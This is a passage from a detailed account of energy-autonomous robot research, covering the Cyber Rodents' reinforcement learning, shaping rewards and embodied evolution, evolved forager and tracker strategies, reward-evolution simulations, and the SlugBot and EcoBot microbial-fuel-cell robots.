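Suppose that capturing a pack earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, that all estimates start at 0, and that *α* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.9. The first time the robot drives forward onto a pack right in front of it, its estimate for that action rises from 0 to 0.5. On a later attempt, the robot starts one step farther back and drives forward. This step earns no reward, but it brings the robot to the position where driving forward has an estimate of 0.5. The estimate for this earlier step therefore rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23. With more attempts, the estimates rise for positions even farther from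 the pack.

This can take a long time, because a Cyber Rodent began by sending random commands to its wheels and had to bump into a pack by luck. The effect of that success then had to spread back through the estimates for a long series of earlier steps. Elfwing used a version called Sarsa(*λ*), which, after each new step, also corrects the estimates for earlier ones. The correction shrinks with every step back, and the number *λ* controls how fast it shrinks.

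Mating was harder to learn than foraging because the partner moved too. In a 2004 study, Elfwing and colleagues made each robot repeat the same movement for several steps, so that its partner could predict it better. The robots learned much better this way, and the researchers concluded that the repetition was necessary. They later found that the robots could do without it if they had finer categories for their sensor readings and learned with Sarsa instead of Q-learning. (Q-learning updates each estimate as if the robot will take the best available action next, while Sarsa uses the action it actually takes.) Elfwing took the mistake as evidence that people are bad at choosing the settings of a learning program, and that evolution might do it better.

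### Shaping rewards

A shaping reward is an extra reward for progress toward a goal. The term comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, and animal trainers have used the technique to teach pigeons to peck at a chosen spot. Programmers can use shaping rewards to guide a robot that would otherwise get no feedback until it reached a battery.

A badly designed shaping reward can produce the wrong behavior. Elfwing describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for each move toward its destination but no penalty for moving away. At first the cyclist learned to ride in tiny circles near the starting point, collecting the extra reward on every lap.

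Elfwing avoided this problem with a formula that Ng, Harada and Russell had published in 1999:

*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The potential function Φ gives each state a number, which should be higher for states closer to the goal. The robot receives *F* on top of its ordinary reward whenever it moves from state *s* to state *s*′.

Suppose Φ is 2 when a battery pack is far away and 5 when it is near, and *γ* is again 0.9. A step from far to near gives the robot a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. If *α* is 0.5 and all estimates are still 0, Sarsa immediately raises the estimate for this step to 1.25, even if the robot has never captured a pack. A step from near to far gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2.

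The robot gains nothing by going back and forth instead of staying put. The return step comes second, so its reward is multiplied by 0.9, and the round trip earns 2.5 − 0.9 × 3.2 = −0.38. Staying at the far position for the same two steps earns −0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.38. On any route, the potentials of the states in between cancel out. Ng and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions, that a shaping reward of this form never changes which behaviour is best; it changes only how quickly the robot finds that behaviour.

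But the proof doesn't show how to find a good potential. The Cyber Rodents got theirs through evolution. The genotype held the numbers that defined Φ, the connection strengths of the top-level network, and the settings of the learning program, such as *α*, *γ* and *λ*. Doya's group had evolved some of these settings in an earlier experiment. The group gave each simulated robot time to learn, then counted how many packs it captured. The most successful genotypes produced the next generation, and the evolved settings also helped real Cyber Rodents learn.

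Robots did not inherit what their parents had learned, so each new one had to learn to capture batteries from the beginning, though it might do so faster than its parents had. Elfwing compares this to Baldwin's 1896 idea that learning can steer evolution, so that skills early generations have to learn gradually become inborn. A shaping reward can be seen as something like inborn knowledge, because Wiewiora showed mathematically in 2003 that, for almost all common learning programs, adding one has the same effect as starting the robot with the potential Φ as its initial estimates. A Cyber Rodent with a well-evolved potential therefore behaved as if it had been born with a rough idea of which situations were promising.

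This limits what the project could show about the origin of reward. The researchers set the basic rewards, for capturing a battery pack and for mating. Evolution could add a reward for getting closer to a battery, but because of the form of *F*, it could not make batteries worthless or give the robot a new goal. The evolved reward still mattered a good deal in practice, since a robot with a short life may never find the best behaviour without guidance.

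### Many individuals in one robot

Four robots are too small a population for evolution, so Elfwing and colleagues put a group of virtual individuals inside each robot. Each individual had its own genotype and controlled the robot in turn.

In the later and more developed version of the system, a turn went roughly as follows:

1. The robot loaded an individual's genotype, which set up its top-level network, shaping rewards and learning settings.
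2. The individual controlled the robot for a limited time and learned to forage and mate as it went.
3. If it managed to mate with an individual that was controlling another robot, the two exchanged genotypes by infrared.
4. The mating might then produce offspring in the individual's own robot. The chance of this rose with the individual's energy level at that moment.
5. Another individual took over the robot. Individuals with more successful matings were more likely to have offspring in the next generation.

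Individuals in the same robot could never mate with each other because only one was active at a time. They had to get genotypes from another robot, so at least two robots had to be running and able to find each other.

Step 4 made foraging worthwhile even though nobody counted batteries. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance that a mating produces offspring equals the individual's charge as a fraction of a full battery. An individual that mates five times at 80 percent charge can then expect four offspring, while one that neglects its battery and mates eight times at 30 percent can expect only 2.4. Charge helped a Cyber Rodent reproduce, much as it let the Khepera spend more time driving fast.

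Sharing a robot makes it harder to compare controllers fairly. Bredeche and colleagues point out that in embodied evolution nobody returns the robot to a standard starting point between controllers. An individual that takes over in an empty corner may do badly even with a good genotype, while one that takes over beside a battery pack has an easier start. These differences tend to average out over many turns, but that takes time. If each robot held 20 individuals and each needed an hour, one generation would take 20 hours and 40 generations would take more than a month.

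### Evolution with a count of captured batteries

An earlier version of the system, described in *Biologically inspired embodied evolution of survival* (2005), was simpler. Elfwing, Uchibe, Doya and Henrik Christensen taught the robots in advance to forage and mate, so individuals did not have to learn these behaviours during their turns. The genotype specified only a small network that chose which behaviour to use, based on the robot's surroundings and battery level, and set how long the robot would recharge after capturing a battery pack.

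This study explicitly measured fitness as the number of battery packs an individual captured in its lifetime. When two individuals mated, each sent the other its genotype and estimated fitness. Each individual kept the genotype of the best partner it had met so far. Elfwing later noted that the robots always reported their condition truthfully, because the software gave them no way to lie, and suggested studying what would happen if they could deceive their partners.

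The researchers compared this system in simulation with centralized selection, in which one program picks the parents. Individuals under centralized selection captured more batteries, but those that had to find their own mates mated more often. This makes sense because, in the embodied version, an individual that captured slightly fewer batteries but mated with several partners could spread its genotype more widely than one that captured many but never met a partner.

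After 40 generations in simulation, the researchers moved the genotypes to three real Cyber Rodents and continued evolution for about 10 more generations. Average fitness rose significantly on all three robots. This is some of the best evidence from the project that evolution worked on physical machines, although the robots could already forage and mate, and evolution in simulation had already tuned their choices. Some of the improvement may also have come from adapting to the real hardware. When Floreano and Mondada moved evolved controllers from the Khepera to a larger robot, fitness first dropped and then took about 30 generations to recover. *Biologically inspired embodied evolution of survival* describes the hardware experiments as preliminary.

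### Evolution without a fitness score

Two years later the group stopped using the battery count. *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2007) used the system of turns described above, in which individuals learned to forage and mate during their lifetimes. The group submitted the paper to the journal *Adaptive Behavior* in 2007, and it appeared in 2011. Individuals did not send each other information about their fitness. An individual's genotype was rewarded only through successful matings, which depended on the individual's energy.

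In simulation this method did about as well as centralized selection, and better at the start, even though each robot could use only its own energy level and its chance meetings, while a central program can compare every individual with every other.

Evolution also changed how much the robots experimented. A learning robot usually has to try some actions that do not look best, in case one turns out better than expected. The Cyber Rodents chose each action with a probability proportional to *e*^(*Q*/*τ*), where *τ* is called the temperature. If two actions have *Q* estimates of 1 and 0.5, a robot picks the first about 62 percent of the time when *τ* is 1, and more than 99 percent of the time when *τ* is 0.1. In the simulations *τ* quickly evolved to 0, so the robots always took the action that looked best.

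Robots that never explore would normally learn badly, because they settle on the first thing that works. Elfwing's explanation is that the evolved shaping rewards made exploration largely unnecessary by giving a robot feedback at nearly every step on whether it was getting closer to its goal. A second finding supports this. Across 20 simulation runs, the populations that mated most had the lowest values of *λ*. Good feedback at each step made it less necessary for the learning program to pass credit for a distant reward back to earlier steps. But the number of matings was only an indirect measure of how good the shaping rewards were, and a correlation across runs cannot show that they caused *λ* to fall.

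The group then tested the best evolved solutions on two real Cyber Rodents. Both foraging and mating improved at about the same rate as in simulation. A related study of shaping rewards for foraging found no significant difference between a real robot and a simulated one. These tests show that what evolved in simulation could help real robots learn. Evolution itself ran on the real robots in the 2005 experiment, for about 10 generations, but not in these tests.

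Neither study included a group of robots that did not need to recharge, since the populations under centralized selection also had batteries to capture. So the two studies, like McFarland and Spier's simulations, cannot show how much of the robots' behaviour came from needing energy.

### Robots on an electrified floor

An earlier experiment shows that robots can exchange controllers and evolve without having to look for energy. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002, *Embodied Evolution*) built eight simple robots, each 12 cm across with a body made from a plastic food container, and let them evolve together in a 130 by 200 cm pen. The robots had to reach a lamp in the middle, and whenever one did, a built-in routine sent it back to the edge to start again.

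The robots drew current from the floor, which Watson and colleagues had covered with strips of stainless steel tape connected alternately to the positive and negative poles of a power supply. Each robot had four contacts underneath, three in a triangle and one in the centre, so that at least one touched each pole whichever way the robot turned. A small rechargeable cell kept the robot running during brief interruptions. The mathematician Claude Shannon had described the same arrangement in an internal memo at Bell Laboratories in 1950.

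Each robot also had an "energy level", which measured its success and was unrelated to its electrical power, as a footnote in the paper explains. The level ran from 10 to 255. Reaching the lamp added 127 and each broadcast of a gene subtracted 1. A robot with a high level broadcast its genes more often and was less likely to accept genes from others, so the controllers of successful robots spread. A robot whose level fell to the minimum kept driving as before, but was more likely to accept other robots' genes.

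Each controller had only four connection strengths with 16 possible values each, for 65,536 combinations. Every robot started with all four at zero, so it did not move. Within the first 20 minutes the group was reaching the lamp about four times a minute on average, and by the end of the 140-minute runs it did better than robots with a hand-designed controller. Watson and colleagues put the probability that evolution really outperformed their design at 0.935, slightly short of the 0.95 that researchers usually want. Many of the evolved robots drove in loops toward the lamp, which looks less efficient than the hand-designed route but let the motors run faster.

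Watson and colleagues regarded power as a technical problem. Batteries in research robots often lasted no more than two or three hours, and a robot that has to visit a charging station must interrupt its task. The electrified floor prevented these interruptions. They mentioned that a robot's failure to keep itself powered could serve as a measure of fitness, but did not use this measure in their experiment.

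Elfwing took the opposite view and treated recharging as a biological constraint that an experiment on survival should include, so finding energy was part of the Cyber Rodents' task. The two experiments can't be compared directly because the robots had different bodies, controllers and goals. But the lamp experiment does show that exchanging genotypes between robots can work without an energy constraint. If the constraint had a special effect on the Cyber Rodents, it would have to appear in what evolved, such as when the robots foraged.

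### What ran on real batteries

The Cyber Rodents carried real batteries that lost charge, and they could recharge by capturing battery packs. People supplied the charged packs, so the robots' energy autonomy was only partial.

Doya and Uchibe kept a colony of four robots going for hours, the longest physical demonstration that Elfwing describes. The robots used three basic learned behaviours, and evolution had optimized the extra rewards for those behaviours. Most of the experiments in Elfwing's thesis ran in a Matlab simulation of the robots and their surroundings. The energy in those experiments was simulated too, although each part of the model had a counterpart in a real robot with a battery.

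In his thesis, Elfwing names validating its methods on real Cyber Rodents as the main unrealized goal. He gives two large obstacles to running the full system on the robots: evolution and learning both needed many hours of robot operation, and the robots' internal batteries had to be kept charged over a long period.

Elfwing wrote that the simplest solution to the battery problem would be to program the recharging in advance, and cited Doya and Uchibe's work on the colony as a reference. The citation suggests that the robots that ran for hours may have followed a fixed recharging scheme, at least in part. Elfwing did not consider this ideal, because a project on learning under biological constraints ought to let the robot learn or evolve to maintain its own energy. With a fixed scheme, the robot still has to find and catch its battery packs, but a programmer makes some of the decisions that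 the experiment was meant to explain.

Because all the individuals in a Cyber Rodent shared one physical battery, its charge was a poor basis for selecting among them. One that used up most of the charge would leave the next with a nearly empty robot, and a flat battery would stop all of them, good foragers and bad. To compare individuals fairly, the software would need to keep a separate energy level for each.

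The group planned to solve some of these problems with a second version of the robot, which would have an internal battery that was easier to monitor and better control over charging. The top-level network used the energy level to choose between foraging and mating, so a bad reading could lead to a bad choice. The group also intended to build considerably more than four robots, so each would need to hold fewer individuals and a generation would take less time.

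*Adaptive Systems Group*, the web page of Doya's laboratory at OIST in Okinawa, describes two-wheeled robots that the laboratory later built around smartphones. The robots charge at wireless bases. To reproduce, they show each other QR codes containing their genotypes, which the Cyber Rodents transmitted by infrared light. The laboratory is now redesigning the smartphone robots to operate more reliably and manage energy more efficiently.

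The group has continued to study where rewards come from, using simulation. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), Yuji Kanagawa and Doya gave simulated agents reward functions that they inherit from their parents with small mutations. The agents learn to maximize this reward, and they die of hunger or old age. Because the inherited function is the reward itself, evolution can change what an agent finds rewarding, which was not possible with the Cyber Rodents' shaping rewards.

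## Foragers and trackers: what evolved in simulated Cyber Rodent colonies

A Cyber Rodent sometimes saw a battery pack and a possible mate at the same time, and could go after only one. In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, Elfwing and Doya (2014) let simulated colonies evolve for 1,000 generations to see which the robots would choose. Some colonies became polymorphic, meaning that two distinct types of robot lived together. Foragers went for the battery, while trackers waited for the mate if they had enough charge.

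### The colony and its energy rules

Four simulated robots shared an arena 2.5 m square that held between 4 and 16 battery packs. Whenever a robot captured a pack, the pack reappeared at a random place. Elfwing and Doya tried seven numbers of packs and ran evolution ten times with each, for 70 runs in all.

Each robot held 20 individuals. An individual had three turns of 400 steps, each with a new random set of individuals in the other robots, so it lived at most 1,200 steps, or 288 seconds. It began with 400 units of energy and could store up to 500. Every step used one unit, whether the robot was driving or waiting, and every captured pack added 100. The program removed an individual when its energy ran out, so one that caught nothing lasted 400 steps. Surviving all 1,200 steps took about eight packs.

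Energy also affected reproduction, as in the earlier system. After a mating, each partner's chance of producing offspring was its energy divided by 500. At the end of a generation, the program picked 20 of each robot's offspring at random to replace their parents.

### How a robot chose between a battery and a mate

The top-level network, which chose between foraging and mating, had five evolved weights. At every step it calculated

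*w*₁ + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*B* + *w*₄*T* + *w*₅*F*

where *E* is the individual's energy as a fraction of the maximum. *B*, *T* and *F* measure how close the nearest battery pack, tail-lamp and robot face are, from 0 for far away to 1 for very near. Each of these three is −1 if the robot can't see anything of that kind. If the total was above zero, the robot tried to mate or waited for a chance to; otherwise it foraged.

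Two robots had to face each other to mate, because their infrared ports were at the front. Almost every individual went for a pack if it saw only a pack, and tried to mate if it saw only a face. Individuals differed when they saw a pack and the tail-lamp of a robot that was facing away. In that case *F* is −1, and setting the total to zero gives the energy level above which the robot waits for the other to turn around:

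*E*ₘ = −(*w*₁ + *w*₃*B* + *w*₄*T* − *w*₅)/*w*₂

Suppose the five weights are −0.2, 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. With a pack very near (*B* = 1) and a tail-lamp at a medium distance (*T* = 0.5), the threshold is 0.25, so the robot waits if its battery is more than a quarter full. With the pack much farther away (*B* = 0.2), the threshold rises to 0.49.

Elfwing and Doya averaged each individual's threshold over 676 combinations of the two distances. A forager's average was at or very near 1, so it almost never waited, while a tracker's average was lower.

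### Which strategies evolved

Of the 70 final populations, 33 consisted mainly of foragers and 28 mainly of trackers, while 9 were mixed. When Elfwing and Doya looked at the five populations with the most offspring at each number of packs, 35 in all, they found 17 tracker populations, 11 forager populations and 7 mixed ones. Most of the forager populations, 22 of the 33, were therefore in the less fertile half. At four of the seven numbers of packs, the most fertile population was a mixed one.

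The researchers studied one mixed population in detail. It had the most offspring of any population in the runs with only four battery packs.

| | Foragers | Trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Median energy threshold for waiting | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Share of life spent foraging | 77.5% | 57.6% |
| Share of life spent waiting | 0.6% | 21.5% |
| Average charge when mating | 81% | 77% |
| Matings per life, in a colony of their own type | about 10 | about 13 |
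| Offspring per life, in a colony of their own type | about 16 | about 20 |

Trackers spent about a fifth of their lives waiting, mostly at the expense of foraging, but this reduced their charge at mating by only four percentage points. The effect on their offspring follows from the formula that Elfwing and Doya used for average fitness:

*F* = *M*(*E*_own + *E*_other)

Here *F* is the number of offspring and *M* is the number of matings. *E*_own and *E*_other are the average charges of the individual and its partners, as fractions of a full battery. The partner's charge counts because the partner could also use the exchanged genotypes to produce offspring in its own robot.

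In a colony of foragers, *F* is 10 × (0.81 + 0.81), or about 16. In a colony of trackers, it is 13 × (0.77 + 0.77), or about 20. The trackers could expect about 5 percent fewer offspring from each mating, but they mated 30 percent more often. With 13 matings, they would have matched the foragers even if their average charge had fallen to about 62 percent.

### Why a quarter of the colony could remain foragers

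Foragers persisted even though trackers had more offspring. To find out why, Elfwing and Doya took foragers and trackers from the last generation of the mixed population, combined them in fixed proportions, and tested each proportion 100 times. Foragers did better the rarer they were.

Two foragers rarely wait for each other, so they mate only if they happen to meet face to face. A forager among trackers mates much more easily, because the trackers follow its movements and are ready when it turns around. Foragers mated 0.88 times as often as trackers when they made up seven eighths of the colony, and 1.02 times as often when they made up one eighth.

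Foragers also had slightly more charge than trackers. In a colony that is three quarters trackers, the average partner has a charge of about 0.78, so a forager can expect 0.81 + 0.78 = 1.59 offspring per mating and a tracker 0.77 + 0.78 = 1.55. A forager has more offspring than a tracker if it mates more than about 97.5 percent (1.55/1.59) as often, which foragers do when they are rare but not when they are common.

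Foragers and trackers had equal numbers of offspring when about 25 percent of the colony were foragers, or one robot in each group of four. This mixture is evolutionarily stable because the foragers' share falls when it is above this level, as they then have fewer offspring than trackers, and rises when it is below.

Elfwing and Doya describe the foragers as parasitic because they benefit from other robots' waiting without waiting themselves, but the foragers did little harm to the colony. According to OIST's news article *Look Who's Evolving Now*, the success of the mixed populations meant that having both strategies in certain proportions gave the best chance of proliferation. The mixing tests support this only weakly, because trackers alone had almost as many offspring as the best mixture.

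The trackers came in two kinds by the last generation. Strong trackers waited at an average charge of about 22 percent or more, and weak trackers at about 48 percent or more. In colonies of a single type, foragers averaged 16.2 offspring each, weak trackers 18.2 and strong trackers 19.7. The highest average Elfwing and Doya found was 19.9, in a colony with seven strong trackers to every forager. All three types could persist together, and at some proportions selection between them was so weak that their numbers could drift by chance.

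The tests don't explain why nearly half of the 70 runs ended with foragers alone. In the population tested, trackers had more offspring than foragers even when trackers were rare, so they should have been able to spread. Waiting for a partner may have helped less in other colonies, since an individual that is bad at mating gains little by waiting. Colonies differed in how quickly their members learned to mate, and each step saved per mating was associated with about one more offspring.

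The mixed populations also depended on how the program combined genotypes. The five weights that controlled the choice were next to each other at the start of the 51-number genotype, and crossover was rare, so an offspring had only a 0.8 percent chance of inheriting some of these weights from each parent. Elfwing and Doya thought that more frequent mixing might have prevented two distinct types from evolving.

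They also noticed that their results resembled those of an experiment by Da Rold, Petrosino and Parisi (2011), whose robots were male or female from the start. Females could not reproduce for a while after each successful mating. The males evolved to eat whatever food they found while searching for mates, much like foragers, and fertile females evolved to wait, much like trackers. Elfwing told OIST that he next wanted to see whether his robots, which all had the same reproductive role, would divide into males and females.

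### Energy for survival and energy for offspring

Robots that recharged at every opportunity, the most cautious strategy in these colonies, had fewer offspring than those that took time to wait for a mate. An average tracker still had about 385 units of energy when it mated, enough to run for another 92 seconds without a battery pack. Even a strong tracker at its threshold of 22 percent could run for about 26 more seconds.

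High charge therefore helped most robots more by making each mating more likely to produce offspring than by keeping them alive. A robot with 200 units was in no immediate danger, but its chance of producing offspring was half that of a robot with 400. Elfwing and Doya did not separate these two effects. They could have done so by running colonies in which robots still died at zero but had the same chance of offspring at any charge. If foragers had evolved to recharge mainly because it helped them reproduce, the habit should have weakened or disappeared in those colonies.

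The learning programs dealt with survival even less directly. They were rewarded only for captures, matings and progress toward them, and running out of energy brought no penalty. The foraging program used only the angle and distance to the nearest pack, so it learned the same approach whether the battery was full or nearly flat. Only the evolved network used the battery level, and evolution adjusted that network according to how many offspring the robots that carried it left.

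*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), which is outside the Cyber Rodent programme, rewards persistence directly. An agent earns 1 for every step on which at least one copy of its genotype is alive, plus a fraction of 1 for each related genotype, depending on how many genes they share. If one living relative shares three quarters of its genes, the agent earns 1.75 per step. This rewards the survival of the genotype, which may outlast any individual that carries it.

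The number of battery packs had no detectable effect on whether foragers, trackers or a mixture evolved, although colonies with more packs had more charge and more offspring. Changing the number of packs was the closest the experiment came to varying how hard energy was to find. There were only ten runs at each number, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Energy may also never have been scarce enough to matter, since even in the four-pack colony described above, both types mated with their batteries more than three quarters full. No colony had unlimited energy, so the experiment can't show what the robots would have evolved to do if they didn't need to recharge.

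### Smartphone robots and a proposal to start with survival

Doya's laboratory had meanwhile returned to physical machines with its smartphone robots. The phones gave them a fast processor and many sensors in a small body, and the robots could stand up and balance on two wheels. They used real rather than simulated energy, and people supplied the charging bases. OIST reports no evolution experiment with a colony of these robots comparable to the 2014 simulations.

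Doya and Taniguchi (2019) used the Cyber Rodent results in *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence* to argue for a different approach to artificial intelligence. They objected that developers usually define a problem, collect data for it and then train a system to solve it. A system that does well on many such problems might be only a collection of specialized systems with a switch between them, whereas animals can find new goals for themselves.

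They proposed that an agent should acquire the ability to survive and reproduce before anyone asks it to do a particular task. A robot would need to capture energy, avoid danger and pass on its program. It would then explore its surroundings, guided by rewards for things like learning something new. People would teach it useful tasks only after that, with social rewards like those we use for animals and children.

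Doya and Taniguchi admitted that this approach was indirect and might seem like a daydream, but they thought it the surest route to autonomous agents as flexible as people. Developers could avoid repeating the whole history of life by starting with designs that already work and letting robots copy learned behaviour from each other over the internet. Doya and Taniguchi also hoped that agents developed this way would be less likely to need explicit rules against destroying themselves or doing things that others hate.

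The 2014 colonies give little support to that last hope. Foragers evolved under this kind of pressure to survive and reproduce, and they prospered by exploiting other robots. Doya and Taniguchi's summary of the experiment makes the foragers sound more cautious than they were. It says they mated only when fully charged, but the 2014 paper reports that they tried to mate whenever they saw only a partner's face. The experiment also didn't test general intelligence, since the robots only had to forage and mate. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text, have since become very flexible without first having to survive and reproduce.

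The proposal also applies to software. Doya and Taniguchi wrote that, for a software agent, survival means that people continue to use it, and reproduction means that its copies spread. Such an agent may never have to find energy, but it depends on other agents, in Pfeifer and Scheier's sense, because it lasts only as long as people find it worth running.

### Letting the rewards themselves evolve

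Evolution could change the basic rewards in Kanagawa and Doya's 2024 simulation, unlike in the 2014 colonies. Each agent inherited one number for how rewarding it found food and another for how rewarding it found movement. Both started near zero, and either could become negative. Agents lost energy over time and when they moved, and those with little energy were more likely to die and less likely to reproduce.

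After about ten million steps, nearly all agents in all five standard runs found food rewarding. The reward for movement became slightly negative in three runs, which saved energy, but strongly positive in the other two. The positive values surprised Kanagawa and Doya, because constant movement wastes energy. They suggested that a positive reward for movement may help newborn agents explore before they learn to find food.

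The supply of energy affected what evolved in these simulations. In an arena a quarter smaller with the same amount of food, agents lived about 19 times as long on average, and the reward for food stayed close to zero. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that food was so easy to find that agents hardly needed a reward for it. Longer lives probably also meant fewer generations in the same number of steps, so the reward had less chance to evolve. Agents in the standard arena had a much smaller margin for survival. When Kanagawa and Doya raised the agents' basic energy consumption by half, 30 percent of test populations died out, and when they doubled it, 90 percent did.

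A later simulation added predators. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) argued that a fear of predators has to be inborn because an animal cannot learn from its own death. They gave each agent two more inherited numbers, which set the reward for seeing predators and for seeing prey. They modeled fear as a negative reward for seeing a predator. This reward affects what an agent learns to do, but the simulation does not show that the agent feels afraid.

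Most prey evolved a fear of predators, and this fear was stronger when predators could catch prey more easily. But in two of the five standard runs, most prey evolved to find predators rewarding. They also evolved a strong attraction to other prey, which may have protected them by keeping them in groups. In another run, a lineage that stayed in groups coexisted with one that relied on turning away from predators, much as foragers and trackers coexisted.

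Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that cost an agent 10 units of energy, a serious loss since prey typically needed 20 to 30 units to reproduce. But in all five runs that did not end in extinction, the agents evolved to find pitfalls rewarding. Food had built up around the pitfalls, probably because agents ate the food in safer places first, and an agent with enough energy could survive several collisions. Many agents died near the pitfalls, but those that kept away would have missed much of the food.

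## EcoBot-I and EcoBot-II: running on sugar and dead flies

The tortoises and the Cyber Rodents ran on electricity that people had already generated. In the late 1990s a group at the University of the West of England in Bristol set out to build robots that generated their own electricity from food. The group first planned a robot that hunted slugs, then built EcoBot-I, which ran on sugar, and EcoBot-II, which could run on dead flies.

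### SlugBot

Owen Holland, who later published the notes on Grey Walter's tortoises, led the slug project. The Malacological Society, whose members study molluscs, reported a British government award to build a small team of robots. Farmers Weekly's *Slug-digesting robot in development* (1997) described a plan for the robots to pick up slugs in crop fields and drop them into a digester. The slugs would ferment there and give off methane, which would recharge the robots' batteries. British farmers were spending about £10 million a year on slug pellets, which also harm birds and other animals.

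Slugs suited a first attempt at a robot predator because they are slow and have no hard shell. Fields of winter wheat can hold up to 200 of them per square metre. The digester and generator would stay in one place, since hauling them over soft ground would use too much energy. The robots would bring slugs to this station and recharge there. Unlike the charging station in Brussels, it would run on what the robots caught.

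*SlugBot*, a project web page from the University of the West of England, explains how the robot found slugs. A 1.5 m arm on a turntable scanned the ground, so the robot could search a wide area without driving. The arm carried a camera and a red light, under which slugs look bright and plants look dark. Stones look bright too, so to tell them apart from slugs, the software drew a square around the largest bright patch, with sides as long as the patch, and measured how much of the square the patch filled. A slug 32 mm long and 6 mm wide fills about 19 percent of its square, while a round stone fills about 79 percent.

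*SlugBot* (Kelly, Holland and Melhuish, 2000) described the project as an attempt to develop the world's first artificial predator, which would live free on farmland with gas from slugs as its only source of energy. The prototype fell well short of this. When the project ended in 2001, the robot could find and "almost collect" slugs in the laboratory, where the team used a plastic one. Its gripper could not reach into deep dips in the ground. According to the University of the West of England's *Towards True Robot Autonomy*, it also could not navigate, so it could not have returned to a station.

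Other accounts describe a more capable gripper. Kelly and Melhuish (2001) reported that the robot hunted and caught slugs in trials under field-like conditions. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, based on a visit to the team about ten years later, says the arm caught slugs without trouble but the methane equipment would never have produced enough energy. *Microbial Fuel Cell Based Thermosensor for Robotic Applications* (Greenman, Mendis and colleagues, 2021) says SlugBot recognised and collected slugs but did not use them, which is consistent with all the accounts. The EcoBots that followed could digest food but not hunt for it.

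### How a microbial fuel cell works

The team replaced the methane plant with microbial fuel cells, which are small enough for a robot to carry. A microbial fuel cell has two compartments with a membrane between them and an electrode in each. Bacteria live in liquid in one compartment, away from the air. The cell produces a current in four steps:

1. The bacteria break down food, which releases electrons and protons. Many bacteria would normally pass the electrons to oxygen, but there is none in the compartment, so the electrons can go to the electrode there, called the anode.
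2. The electrons flow from the anode through an outside circuit to the other electrode, the cathode. A motor or a capacitor in this circuit can use some of their energy.
3. The protons cross the membrane to the cathode side. Without this movement, charge would build up and the current would stop.
4. At the cathode, another substance takes up the electrons. If that substance is oxygen, it also combines with the protons to form water:

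O₂ + 4H⁺ + 4e⁻ → 2H₂O

The electrons must also get from the bacteria to the anode. Some fuel cells contain an added chemical called a mediator, which enters a bacterium, picks up electrons and releases them at the anode. Melhuish and colleagues found that such mediators degrade after three or four weeks, after which a person has to replace them. Other bacteria make their own mediator by turning sulphate into sulphide, and some species attach to the anode and pass electrons to it directly.

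A microbial fuel cell gives about 0.7 volts with nothing connected to it. Melhuish and colleagues measured an average output of about 20 microwatts per cell at 0.35 volts, a current of about 57 microamps. At that rate, producing one watt would take 50,000 cells. Each EcoBot had eight. EcoBot-II's were connected in series, which adds their voltages, so eight average cells would supply 160 microwatts at 2.8 volts.

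An ordinary AA battery stores far more energy for its weight than a microbial fuel cell. The University of the West of England's *Energy Autonomy* gives 604 joules per gram for the battery and 1.33 for one of its fuel cells. But a fuel cell can keep producing current for as long as its bacteria stay alive and have food, while the battery runs down for good. Habermann and Pommer had earlier kept a stack of cells running for five years.

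### Why the cathode matters

A microbial fuel cell uses up both its food and the substance that accepts electrons at the cathode. In laboratory cells, this substance is often ferricyanide, a dissolved chemical that works very well at first. But each arriving electron converts a little of it, and the arriving protons gradually make the liquid acidic. A robot with ferricyanide cathodes therefore stops when the chemical runs out, even if it has plenty of food, and it can't find more ferricyanide in a field or a sewer.

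Melhuish and colleagues compared ferricyanide cathodes with oxygen cathodes, which draw oxygen from the air, in a 27-day bench test. The ferricyanide cells initially produced about twice as much power, but after roughly a week their output fell and that of the oxygen cells rose. The oxygen cells were also lighter, at 78 g each compared with 105 g.

An oxygen cathode has to stay damp for protons to reach it. The reaction produces water, and Ieropoulos and colleagues reported that this was eventually enough to keep the cathode working. Until then, someone had to wet the electrodes by hand.

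### EcoBot-I

EcoBot-I was a plastic foam disc 22 cm across that had two driven wheels and weighed 960 g in total. Its fuel cells contained *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, with the dye methylene blue as the mediator and ferricyanide at the cathode. The fuel was refined sugar, which Melhuish and colleagues called glucose in 2004 and sucrose in 2006.

The robot had no battery or solar panel. In *Artificial Metabolism*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman described it as the first robot to run directly and entirely on power from bacteria. An earlier machine, Stuart Wilkinson's Gastrobot at the University of South Florida, had also used bacteria and sugar, but to charge batteries. Gastrobot ran on a fixed track and needed 18 hours of charging for 15 minutes of movement.

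EcoBot-I steered toward a lamp using two light sensors and a circuit that powered one motor or both, depending on which sensor received more light. The University of the West of England's *EcoBot I* reports that the robot charged for about 30 seconds, then moved for about two seconds, and covered 80 cm in 20 minutes. The team repeated the trip to the lamp seven times.

The fuel cells delivered about 37 joules, or 1.56 percent of the energy in the sugar. The cells were sealed, so nothing carried away the bacteria's waste, and according to The Engineer, the robot eventually poisoned itself with its by-products.

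### EcoBot-II

For EcoBot-II, the team replaced each ingredient that a robot could not find outdoors. The robot could run on dead flies or rotten fruit instead of refined sugar. Bacteria from a sewage works replaced both *E. coli* and the added dye, since the mixture included species that make sulphide and others that attach to the anode. The team also used air instead of ferricyanide, except in some comparison tests.

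A mixed community of bacteria can digest many kinds of food, because one species can feed on what another leaves behind. In bench tests of eight refined foods, chitin, which insect shells are made of, gave the most power, at 33 microwatts per cell. Starch gave the least, at about 10. In a further test, whole dead flies gave about 39 microwatts. The flies did not need to be ground up, and only fibrous pieces of wing and leg remained.

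ZKM's *Bristol Robotics Laboratory*, a museum text, credits EcoBot-II with four behaviours:

- *Sensing.* A small electronic thermometer measured the air temperature, and two light sensors detected the lamp.
- *Processing.* A microprocessor built into the radio unit handled the temperature reading.
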